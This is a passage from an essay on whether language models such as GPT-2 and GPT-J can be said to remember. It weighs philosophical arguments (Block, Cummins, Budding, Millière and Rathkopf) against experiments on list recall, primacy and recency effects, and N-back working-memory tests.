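An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

A table for recall would be smaller but still impossible to build. If each text pairs ten of 100 names with ten of 100 objects and ends with a question about one of the ten people, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁰ possible texts, even with the same filler every time. GPT-J has only about six billion parameters. A procedure that finds the earlier mention of the name and copies the object next to it would answer the question in every text.

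Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His opponents could change their definition to require sensible responses without a search that grows exponentially, as Daniel Dennett suggested to him. Block replies that this concedes his point, since it puts a condition on the internal processing. This is a good reply, and it also applies to memory. Anyone who argues that GPT-J must really remember because a table would be too big is relying on a fact about GPT-J's internals. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument on different grounds, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

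#### The table's lack of generality

Lookup tables also can't deal with new cases. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman then discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. In one version, they left a quarter of the possible games out of the training data. On games from the full range, 99.98% of this model's moves were still legal, which a table of memorised sequences could not have achieved. The figure for the model trained without the gap was 99.99%.

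Yetman doesn't think success on new cases proves any particular alternative, though. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, but may also have tried every road or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn.

A network can also change its method during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes "grokking", in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution. The model does well on the training examples both before and after the switch, so testing it on them can't show which method it is using, but testing it on new examples is much more informative.

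Language models are not lookup machines in Block's literal sense. Millière and Buckner point out that the models produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's thought experiment still shows that behaviour can be good evidence of memory without constituting memory.

### Parts and activities

The philosophers of science Carl Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini regard a functional analysis as the sketch of a mechanism. In their view, a complete explanation fills in the sketch by identifying the parts, what each one does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Craver's test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism is that changing the part should change the behaviour, and getting the system to produce the behaviour should change what the part is doing.

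One of Cummins's examples shows where they differ. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and Cummins accepts the recipe's steps as an analysis of how they do it. But the whole person performs every step, so the analysis doesn't identify any parts of the cook. Similarly, the four steps of linking, keeping, selecting and producing are a recipe for recalling Paul's guitar. Craver and Piccinini would want to know which layers and heads carry out each step.

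Researchers have found something like this for a few behaviours in small models. Kelly cites a study of how GPT-2 Small works out which person named in a sentence receives something. The study identified 26 attention heads in seven groups, each with its own role. Kelly adds that a complete catalogue of such circuits would still not be a theory of the whole system, just as a parts list is not a theory of an engine.

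A defender of Cummins can reply that leaving out the parts is sometimes an advantage. The same four steps might explain recall in two models that carry them out with different heads, and a description of the heads in either model would not show what the two models have in common.

Craver and Piccinini's standard is also a standard for explaining a capacity, which is different from having one. People knew that dogs remember long before anyone knew about neurons. Not being able to fully explain how GPT-J predicts "guitar" is therefore no reason to deny that it remembered, but saying that it has a memory doesn't yet explain the prediction.

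### Conforming, tacit knowledge and explicit representation

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends a position between looking only at behaviour and requiring a readable record inside the system. Budding takes this position from the philosopher Martin Davies, who introduced it in 1990 in a discussion of neural networks.

The weakest relation a system can have to a rule is to conform to it, which means only that its inputs and outputs match the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform both to a rule about the shape of their ears and to one about the shape of their pupils. When the model is asked about Paul, the answer "guitar" matches the rule "give the object that belongs to this person", but it also matches "give the first object in the text". Asking about Ann would distinguish the two rules, but only by the model's behaviour, and nothing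 inside the model has to correspond to either rule.

The strongest relation is explicit representation. An expert system may store the entry "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and look it up to answer questions about the capital. An observer with access to the database can read the entry.

Tacit knowledge requires the answers to related inputs to share a cause inside the system, even if the fact can't be read off directly. Budding imagines a network that correctly completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If it has tacit knowledge, one inner structure is involved in all the Eiffel Tower answers and a different one in all the Brandenburg Gate answers. Altering the first structure would change every answer about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately might behave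 the same way, but altering one memorised entry would change only one answer.

Davies also required related inputs to have a common property that triggers the shared cause. He thought neural networks with distributed representations would fail this requirement, because the activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the activity in "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that the patterns only need to be close together, as they are in language models.

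Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited GPT-J's weights so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to differently worded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone. She calls this evidence preliminary, since the edits sometimes failed to carry over or had unwanted effects. Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the method had located the fact.

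#### What this would mean for Paul's guitar

The model learned about the Eiffel Tower in training, but the fact that Paul has a guitar appears only in the prompt. Any shared cause of its answers about Paul would therefore have to be temporary. Budding does not discuss such cases, but her test can be adapted to them. Suppose the model correctly completes "Paul has a", "The instrument Paul owns is a" and "The guitar belongs to". If it has something like tacit knowledge of the fact, a single intervention on its internal activity should change all three answers without changing its answers about other people.

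In a transformer, an intervention that replaces the activity at the word "guitar" with the activity for "drum" could change every answer about Paul's instrument, but this may show only that the model uses the word. An intervention that left the guitar and the bike in place and changed only who has which would reveal more. Millière and Buckner cite work by Feng and Steinhardt that suggests this is possible. On some tasks, the models in that work linked people with their attributes through vectors that work like matching labels.

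The shared cause could be either a particular memory or a capacity for memory. A state involved in every answer about Paul's guitar would be a candidate for *a memory*, meaning one remembered fact. A group of attention heads that retrieves information about Paul's guitar, Ann's bike and everyone else's belongings would be a candidate for *memory* as a capacity. Disabling those heads should damage the model's recall of everyone's belongings. A model could have the heads and still keep no fact about Paul after finishing its prediction, so finding the capacity would not show that the model retains anything.

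The line "Paul: guitar" in a reasoning trace or a saved note could count as an explicit representation of the fact, but only if the system used it to produce the answer. Kelly cites evidence that models sometimes represent the correct answer internally before they write out the reasoning, so the system may not have used the line. A simple test would be to change the line to "Paul: drum" and check whether the answer changes.

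The original sentence in the prompt is harder to classify because, as with Otto's notebook, the dispute is over what counts as part of the system. If the prompt counts, the model has an explicit representation of Paul's guitar from the start, since anyone can read the sentence. If only the network counts, the sentence is just an input.

Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, and a shared cause may not be enough for memory either. But her test excludes the lookup table, which has a separate entry for every text, without requiring a model to work like a brain. This makes it a better minimum standard for a mechanistic claim than conformity or a readable record.

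### Failures and unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that researchers can also be unfair to language models by judging them too much by human standards. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student may do well without competence by cheating, or do badly despite having it because of panic. Researchers often point out that a model's success may not show competence, but they point out much less often that its failure may not show a lack of competence.

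#### Treating failure as proof of incapacity

Millière and Rathkopf call this error "auxiliary oversight", because it involves overlooking possible causes of failure that are not part of the capacity under test. One such cause is an extra task demand. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often indicated a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, because answering also required making explicit judgements about grammar.

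Unequal test conditions can also distort comparisons between people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

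Sometimes a model only needs more computation to answer correctly. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. In one test, it read about someone who needed larger jars for some glow sticks and had to decide whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

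One process can disrupt another. Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer that had developed a general method for a type of addition could still get new problems wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method.

Similar problems could affect tests of memory and may explain some failures on the N-back task. But blaming auxiliary demands could make it too easy to explain away every failure. Millière and Rathkopf therefore propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. They conclude that the most direct way to check this is to look inside the model.

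So claims about competence are not purely behavioural. Block makes a similar point about people, who supposedly have the competence to understand sentences of any length if one ignores boredom, distraction and limited memory. One already has to distinguish between mechanisms in the mind to say what should be ignored.

It is especially hard to decide what is auxiliary when testing memory. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a mathematics problem mentally but solves it immediately with pen and paper. Providing paper makes sense if the test is about mathematics, but if it is about working memory, the paper removes what the test is supposed to measure, which is why Huang and colleagues object to scratchpads. Interference raises a similar problem. Suppose a model confuses Paul's guitar with Pavel's violin because the names are alike. Psychologists regard such confusions as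 part of how memory works, not as an outside obstacle to it. Researchers therefore have to say what they mean by memory before they can decide which failures to excuse.

#### Treating a non-human method as no capacity

Millière and Rathkopf call this second error "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a model that learns a general method for adding numbers can add, even if people use a different method, because what matters is whether the method is robust and works for new cases. They agree with Block that some methods don't count, since a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition. By their standard, attention can be a real way of recalling Paul's guitar if it also works for unfamiliar names, objects and filler, even if people do nothing similar.

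One objection is that human cognition should be the standard because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. One reply borrows the idea of "investigative kinds" from the philosopher Ali Boyle. On this view, researchers can use human memory as an initial template for what to look for, but a model doesn't have to match every feature of it. As they learn more about the model's mechanisms, they can revise their description of the capacity and look again. They may eventually need categories that fit language models better than any psychologists have used for people. Beckmann and Queloz also call for new concepts to fit the models' unfamiliar ways of working.

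Treating memory as an investigative kind is a sensible way to begin research, but it doesn't settle what to call the result. If researchers look for memory and find something very different, they might broaden the meaning of "memory" or conclude that they have found something else.

### Memory as a kind of mechanism

The case for functional attribution so far assumes that "memory" names a function, as "valve-lifter" does. But it could name a particular kind of mechanism, as "camshaft" does. A system with a sufficiently different mechanism would then have something other than memory, however well it did the same job.

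Block defends his claim about the lookup machine using the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work on words for natural kinds, such as "gold". Fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance, and people who say it isn't gold are not changing the meaning of the word. Block argues that something can likewise meet all the usual criteria for being an X and still not be one, because it belongs to a different scientific kind from the things people have been calling X.

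On this view, people have mainly used the word "memory" for something that happens in humans and other animals. If scientists found that it always works through a lasting trace, as the causal theory says, then a transformer that computes everything afresh from the text would not be remembering, even if it never gave a wrong answer about Paul.

In response to some versions of this argument, Millière and Rathkopf say that if the definition of a capacity includes its physical implementation in the brain, a language model logically cannot have that capacity, and no experiment could be relevant. They therefore want to compare people and models at the algorithmic level.

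But someone who thinks that memory is a natural kind doesn't have to define it in terms of neurons. They could define it as leaving a trace and reactivating it, a process that some machines might share and others lack. Researchers could still find out whether a given system has memory. This version of the argument is therefore not obviously chauvinistic, and it is the best reason to think that the mechanism matters.

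The argument is weakest in assuming that human memory is a single kind of thing, which many psychologists would reject. If "memory" already covers several different mechanisms, including another is easier to justify. Narrower terms such as "episodic memory" are more likely to name one kind of mechanism, so applying them to a language model requires more evidence about what happens inside it. "Memory" also has an established functional meaning in computing, where it refers to storage that nobody expects to work like a brain.

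The choice of word matters most when people use it to make predictions. Members of a natural kind usually share many properties besides the ones people first used to recognise them. If GPT-J's recall were the same kind of process as human short-term memory, psychologists' findings about rehearsal and forgetting would be reasonable first guesses about GPT-J. If the two only do a similar job, researchers have to test each finding on the model. Similarly, a mechanic needs to know that a part is a camshaft, not just that it lifts valves, to predict how it will wear.

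## Recall measured from a model's predictions, without instructions

A psychologist can ask a person to memorise a list of words and repeat it, but a language model may fail such a test because it misinterprets the request. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing texts, like the story about Paul's guitar, in which the next word can be predicted only from something earlier in the text.

### Surprisal and repeat surprisal

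In the texts that Armeni and colleagues used in 2022, a woman named Mary writes down a list of nouns before a meeting, has a cup of coffee afterwards, and then reads the list again. In most lists the nouns are unrelated ("county, muscle, vapor"), so a model can't reliably predict the second list without using the first.

They measured how well a model predicted each noun by its surprisal, which is high when the model gave the noun a low probability:

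$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Each extra bit of surprisal means half the probability. A noun with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits, and a noun with a probability of 0.87 has a surprisal of 0.2 bits. Repeat surprisal is the average for the second list, $\bar{s}(L_2)$, as a percentage of the average for the first, $\bar{s}(L_1)$:

$$\text{repeat surprisal} = \frac{\bar{s}(L_2)}{\bar{s}(L_1)} \times 100$$

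If a model averages 10 bits on the first list and 0.2 bits on the second, its repeat surprisal is 2%. A score of 100% means the first list made no difference.

Both averages leave out the first noun in the list. From the second noun onwards, a model could do well by finding the previous noun earlier in the text and predicting whatever followed it, and some attention heads do roughly that. So a low score shows that a model can continue a list it has started to repeat, but not that it could have started the list by itself.

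### Recall in GPT-2 and in an LSTM

Armeni and colleagues made 230 lists of ten nouns by rotating 23 original lists, so that each noun appeared in every position. The second list had the same nouns in the same order as the first, the same nouns in a different order, or new nouns. The table gives the median repeat surprisal for unrelated nouns in two transformers.

| Model | Same list | Same nouns reordered | New nouns |
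|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Transformer trained on Wikitext-103 | 88% | 92% | 99% |

The new nouns are the control, because any noun might become a little easier to predict later in the text. In GPT-2, this effect accounted for only four percentage points.

The result for reordered lists shows that GPT-2 also used the order of the nouns. Suppose a model gave equal probability to every noun in the list that had not yet been repeated, and none to any other word. After the first noun there would be nine options, then eight, and so on, so its surprisal would average about 2 bits per noun. If the first list averaged 10 bits per noun, the repeat surprisal would be about 20%. GPT-2's was much higher, probably because it gave high probabilities to the nouns that came next in the original order.

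GPT-2's recall score hardly changed when the list grew from three nouns to ten, whereas people usually recall less accurately as a list gets longer. The score also hardly changed when the filler text grew from 26 tokens to 435. Changing the name Mary to John didn't matter, nor did putting the words that introduced the lists in a random order.

The Wikitext model has the same twelve-layer design as GPT-2 but was trained on much less text, all from Wikipedia. Its recall was far weaker, which fits the paper's view that the design alone is not enough for strong recall. Versions with one or three layers recalled some of the nouns but not their order. The transformer with random weights showed no recall, scoring 100% whether or not the list was repeated.

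In another experiment, Armeni and colleagues shuffled the rows of the matrices that produce GPT-2's queries and keys. On lists of ten related nouns, repeat surprisal rose from 3% to 90%, and the original order no longer had any advantage. GPT-2's recall therefore depended on attention patterns it had learned. But shuffling all twelve layers at once probably damages much more than recall, so this experiment can't show which parts of the model are responsible for it.

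With 26 tokens of filler, the LSTM's surprisal fell by only about 5%, and only when both lists came from the same category, such as birds. With four tokens of filler, it fell by 5% for three unrelated nouns and 12% for three related ones. It fell just as much whether or not the nouns were in their original order. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM kept a "gist" of the list rather than the individual words.

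The LSTM was also trained on Wikitext, so the fair comparison is with the transformer that scored 88%, not with GPT-2. The LSTM and this transformer predicted ordinary text about equally well. The gap in recall between them is much smaller than the gap between the LSTM and GPT-2, but of the two, only the transformer was sensitive to individual words and their order.

Armeni and colleagues say the transformers have "something akin to a working memory system". This claim goes further than their results, because repeating a list requires only short-term memory.

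### When recall appears during training

In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) studied when models learn to retrieve words verbatim from their context. They tested Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, on lists of three nouns, using eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

The models began to show recall after about one billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Recall levelled off at about four billion tokens, or about 20 billion in the two smallest models. By the end of training, repeating the list reduced surprisal by nearly 100% in most of the models and by about 80% in the two smallest. When the second list contained new nouns, surprisal changed by less than 10%.

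A model's architecture is the same before and after this rise, so the rise is strong evidence that recall is learned. The timing of the rise may also explain the weak Wikitext model, since Wikitext-103 has about 100 million words, a tenth of what the Pythia models had processed when their recall began. The comparison is rough, because a model can go through the same text several times.

The follow-up also provides some data on the first noun, which had been omitted. In a fully trained model with 70 million parameters, surprisal fell by 62% on the first noun of the repeated list and by 95% on the last. So even a small model can begin a list from memory, though it does better once the repetition is under way.

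During part of training, the models also recalled concrete nouns such as "whisky" better than abstract ones such as "respite", as people do in some memory tests. The advantage was 7 to 17 percentage points when recall first appeared, but by the end of training it remained only in the three smallest models, where it was slight. People learn concrete words partly by seeing and handling the things the words name, which these models can't do. In 2024 Armeni and colleagues suggested that concrete nouns occur in less varied contexts, where a repetition is more likely, which would make the cause of the models' advantage purely statistical.

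### Janik's comparison with human memory

Janik tested whether a model's recall has the same peculiarities as a person's. He gave GPT-J lists of up to 20 facts about what people own, what their jobs are or where they live. He ran 150 trials for each position in a list, enough to keep the standard error of each accuracy figure to about four percentage points.

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. Both are small by current standards, and their scores don't show how much current models can recall. The patterns are still worth studying because the dispute about their cause applies to newer models too.

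#### Position and elaboration

For all three kinds of fact, GPT-J best recalled those at the beginning and end of a list. Accuracy on the first two or three facts and the last one or two stayed about the same however long the list was. Janik also tested Pythia models of several sizes. All showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the smallest showed no recency at all.

People often remember something better if they learn more about it. Janik added details to three of the facts in a list of 19, for example that Paul's guitar is electric and that he plays it in a local garage band. GPT-J then completed "Paul has a" correctly more often. But the extra words give the model's attention mechanism more positions with information suggesting a guitar, so this result doesn't require anything like the deeper processing that psychologists might use to explain the effect in people.

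#### Interference and decay

To imitate decay, Janik put more and more repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" between a list of ten facts and the question. Accuracy eventually declined, but slowly. To imitate interference, he replaced some of this filler with ten new facts that didn't contradict the old ones. Accuracy fell more than with a similar length of filler alone. It fell most, and the recency effect disappeared, when the new facts gave the occupations of the people on the list, for example, that Paul, who had a guitar, was a physicist.

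This resembles the human findings, but Janik offers an explanation based on attention. A transformer matches the question against the earlier text, and two facts about Paul may both match.

#### Repetition

Janik also repeated the whole list. This improved recall, and it helped more when ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" came between the two copies than when they came after the second. People also benefit from spacing out repetitions. But in the spaced version, the second copy was also closer to the question, so the result might have been due to recency.

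#### An effect unlike human memory

One result was clearly unlike human memory. GPT-J's accuracy was very low when the question came straight after the list. It rose as Janik added filler between the list and the question, and was highest at around ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty". He calls this "memory formation time", since the model seems to need some further text before it can use the facts.

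A simpler possibility is that "Paul has a", straight after a list of new facts, may look like the start of another one, so a good predictor might favor something other than a guitar. The filler ends the list and makes a repetition more likely. Janik's experiment doesn't test this explanation, but the possibility illustrates a weakness of measuring memory from predictions. A model can give an earlier word a low probability because a different continuation seems more likely, even if it could have used the word.

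### Human writing or architecture?

Janik considers two explanations for the human-like results. Something about transformers might happen to resemble human memory, or people might write in ways that suit their own memories, so that models trained on their texts pick up the same patterns. He thinks the second is much more likely for most of the results, though he accepts that interference may come from the architecture.

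He gives two arguments that recency is learned rather than built into the architecture. First, the smallest Pythia model shows no recency, even though it has the same kind of position encoding as GPT-J. This encoding tells attention where each token is, and might be expected to favour recent tokens. Second, adding filler improved recall, which should not have happened if the architecture favoured recent text.

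The first argument is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't show that the training text has to reflect human memory. The second is weaker, because the architecture might favour recent tokens even if the model also expected the list to continue. Janik acknowledged that the ideal test would use an equally good model with a very different architecture, which did not exist in 2023. Researchers have since run several more direct tests, partly because the U-shaped curve is a practical problem. Models often miss information in the middle of a long document, which engineers call "lost in the middle".

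#### Before any training

An untrained model has learned nothing from human writing, so any position effect in it must come from the architecture. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculated what this effect should be.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model has two layers. Before training, queries and keys don't match in any useful way, so each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. After one layer, the three tokens have equal influence on the last position. In the second layer, the last position averages all three positions again, but the second and third already contain some of the first token. Earlier tokens reach the last position by more routes, so they have more influence on it. The first token ends up with 61% of the influence, the second with 28% and the third with 11%.

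Real transformers also have residual connections, meaning that each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. This gives the last token a direct route to the output. Chowdhury writes one layer as

$$N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$$

where $M$ does the averaging, $I$ leaves every vector as it was, and $\alpha$ is the share that comes from attention. The last row of $N^H$ gives each token's influence after $H$ layers. With two layers and $\alpha = 1/2$, the three shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the least influence.

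Chowdhury found a similar U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, and removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference. A trained Qwen2 still had the U-shape, but the ratio between its highest and lowest points was about 1,000, up from about 100.

This is a serious problem for the view that position effects come only from human writing. But influence here means how much a small change to a token would change the final vector, which isn't the same as recall. An untrained model has a U-shaped influence curve but recalls nothing. The result also matches Janik's recency effect poorly. In the untrained model, only the last token has an advantage at the end, whereas about 30 tokens of filler separated Janik's last fact from the question. After training, the advantage in Qwen2 extended over the last 10 to 15% of the text, so training at least widened it.

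#### In trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied a related theory to ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. In their account, a transformer favours early tokens because no position can attend to later ones, but residual connections and most position encodings shift influence towards recent tokens. Their predictions of each token's influence had an average error of 0.09 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. For half the models, the attention patterns in their calculation did not depend on the text's content.

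However, they measured the strength of the residual connections in the trained models, so their predictions use values set by training. Chowdhury considers this partly circular. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave open how influence relates to accuracy at finding information.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to the predictions of four trained models. The profiles for normal and scrambled texts were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. The bias toward recent words grew stronger in later layers, while the bias toward the earliest words was slight and mostly faded after the early layers.

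This rules out the idea that the models favour certain positions only because their input is a well-formed story. Janik thinks that human writing shaped the weights during training. The experiment doesn't refute that, because it used the same weights for scrambled and unscrambled text.

#### Training without human writing

The most direct test of Janik's explanation is to train models on material without human narrative. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trained small attention networks on artificial sequences of eight items and labels. When the correct answer was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. A U-shape appeared only when the training data put the answer at the beginning or end.

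Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on random lists of 64 nouns. They used three tasks:

- When the models had to recall the whole list in any order, they were nearly perfect and tended to start from the beginning, as people often do.
- When they had to recall only the last few nouns, between one and seven, they showed recency.
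- When they had to do both, the GPT-2 models produced a U-shaped curve. Llama still recalled nearly everything, though it tended to start from either end of the list.

The lists contained English words but no stories, so models can develop human-like position effects without learning how people structure a narrative. Salvatore and colleagues attribute recency to the task, in which the last few nouns came up more often. Primacy also seems to require processing from left to right. It appeared in a recurrent network trained to recall the whole list, but not in T5, a transformer that can attend in both directions when processing the list.

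A primacy effect can also occur without words. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) gave networks lists of random integers and tested whether they could tell if particular integers had been in them. State-space models, which compress the past into a state of fixed size, did best on integers from the beginning of the list. An LSTM did equally well on all positions. Transformers solved the task perfectly, so this experiment can't show whether they would have a primacy effect on a harder task.

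#### A different architecture trained on human text

Falcon Mamba 7B, a large language model that uses a state-space design instead of attention, now allows the comparison Janik wanted. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, a 2025 study of this model, found that its recall was also U-shaped, with a deeper dip in the middle when all the facts used the same relation.

The Mamba result is what we would expect under either explanation. Two very different architectures have similar curves, which could be because both were trained on human text, as Janik proposes, or because both process text from left to right. Morita found primacy in smaller state-space models that had never processed human text.

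#### How well Janik's explanation holds up

Janik was right that training matters, especially for recency, but the later work doesn't support his claim that the patterns probably come from human memory by way of human writing. Primacy depends strongly on architecture, which fits his finding that it appeared in Pythia models of every size. Recency seems to depend more on training, but training on a task that often requires recalling recent items is enough to produce it.

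A weaker version of his claim could still be true. Ordinary text may train models to favour recent information because the next word often depends on it. But that wouldn't show that human memory caused the pattern in the text. Salvatore and colleagues cite work by the psychologist John Anderson and others, who argue that human forgetting is adapted to the world. In news stories and emails, something mentioned recently is more likely to come up again. People and language models might therefore both favour recent information because it tends to be useful, without either having learned to do so from the other.

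Nobody has tested the claim directly on ordinary prose. One test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how soon writers return to what they have mentioned. If Janik is right, the models' recall curves should differ too.

### Similar curves from different mechanisms

The experiments with repeated lists are good evidence for the functional claim that GPT-2 learned to use particular earlier words and their order. Changing the first list changes what the model predicts in the second, and this effect is absent before training.

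The shape of a recall curve is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. In many transformers, several attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, regardless of what that token is. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers where this was strongest. Recall of whole lists got worse, especially at the beginning, while recall of the last few nouns hardly changed. This suggests that primacy in these models depends partly on those heads. Morita's state-space models also show primacy, though they have no attention heads. If two artificial networks can produce the same effect in different ways, finding it in people is little reason to think that people share a mechanism with either network.

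The differences are more informative. Anyone who claims that GPT-2 and GPT-J remember as people do would have to explain why GPT-2 recalled ten nouns about as well as three, and why GPT-J did worst when the question came immediately after the list.

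## Human memory tests given to models as instructions

Chat models can take the memory tests that psychologists give to people, with almost the same instructions. This makes it easy to compare their scores with human ones, but a low score can also have causes that don't involve memory.

A common choice is the N-back task, in which a person sees letters one at a time and judges whether each matches the letter N steps earlier. If N is two and the letters are R, T, R, R, T, the third letter matches the first. The fourth letter, R, is different from the second, T, but the person can easily answer "match" because they have just seen an R.

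People doing the task have to remember the last two letters in order, compare the older one with the new letter, and then drop the older letter, so the task tests updating as well as storage. In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) call it arguably the gold-standard measure of working memory capacity, and report that people's performance typically drops sharply at 3-back. But in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues point out that it is only one of several standard measures and often not the most representative.

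### A human-like limit in GPT-3.5

Gong and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as a preprint in 2023, gave GPT-3.5 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level from 1-back to 3-back. The letters came one per message, and eight in each sequence were matches. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time. They relied mainly on a measure called sensitivity:

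$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of real matches that the model reported, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reported as matches. The function $z$ converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. A model that reports matches at random has a $d'$ of 0, and one with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1.

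GPT-3.5's $d'$ fell steadily and was around 1 at 3-back. Gong and colleagues had chosen 1 as the threshold for capacity, so they concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three, "strikingly similar" to that of people. Its $d'$ still declined when they told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right, and when they asked it to reason step by step. They suggested that ChatGPT's working memory might partly resemble a person's even in its basic workings.

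A stricter threshold would have given a capacity smaller than three. GPT-4 did far better in the same tests, but Gong and colleagues didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost, so they found no limit for it. They also ran a version in which the model had to track the position of an X in a grid, and GPT-3.5 did better on larger grids. They attribute this to positions interfering with each other less when there are more of them. If so, the score depends on how easily the items are confused as well as on how many the model has to track.

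The more basic problem, which Huang and colleagues raised about N-back tests in general, is that the earlier letters were still in the conversation, so GPT-3.5 didn't have to keep them anywhere else.

### Models that performed a different task

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some models were failing because they had misunderstood the task. They used Gong and colleagues' letter sequences but changed the answer format. After each letter, the model had to write that letter, the letter N steps back, and whether the two were identical or different. A wrong answer then showed which letter the model had looked up instead. Each test followed a complete worked example.

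The eight models fell into three tiers. The table shows how often they wrote the correct earlier letter.

| Tier | Models | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| High | Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| High | Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

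When the instructions asked for 2-back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, wrote the immediately preceding letter almost every time, which is the correct response for 1-back. If a person did this, a psychologist would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions and would not use the score to estimate their memory.

Hu and Lewis also measured the probability each model assigned to the answers that would be correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. After 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even with a worked example. Gemma 2 27B assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers only when the prompt included the example, while Llama 3.1 70B did so with the instructions alone.

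They then tried a procedure closer to the one used with people, using short practice sequences and correcting each mistake. Given the letters t, z, t, h, Qwen 1.5 14B again compared each letter with the one just before it. They told it which letter had been two steps back, but in ten attempts it never got two practice sequences in a row right.

#### Drifting into the wrong task

The middle tier had a different problem, seen in Gemma 2 27B, which usually began a 2-back test correctly but gave more 1-back than 2-back answers from about halfway through. Hu and Lewis suspected that each mistake made the same mistake more likely, and tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers with 1-back ones. The more answers they replaced, the more often the model continued with 1-back answers. Correct earlier answers had a much weaker effect.

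This matters for Gong and colleagues' result because GPT-3.5 was also in the middle tier. Gradual drift and a small memory both produce a moderately low score when performance is averaged over a whole sequence. Researchers can tell them apart only by looking at which letters the model retrieved and when.

#### From 1-back to 10-back

Llama 3.1 70B did well enough for Hu and Lewis to continue to 10-back. They also tried graded practice, in which the prompt contained a worked example of every level from 1-back up to the one being tested. The table gives the model's accuracy at judging whether the letters were the same.

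| Task | Without graded practice | With graded practice |
|---|---|---|
| 8-back | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| 9-back | 78.3% | 90.1% |
| 10-back | 71.9% | 84.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, since always answering "different" would score 67%. But with graded practice it also wrote the correct earlier letter 80%, 80% and 72% of the time, which it could not have done by guessing. The extra examples improved performance even though they made the prompt much longer, which would be surprising if the model had been failing because it lacked the capacity to store the letters.

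#### Whether misunderstanding explains the low scores

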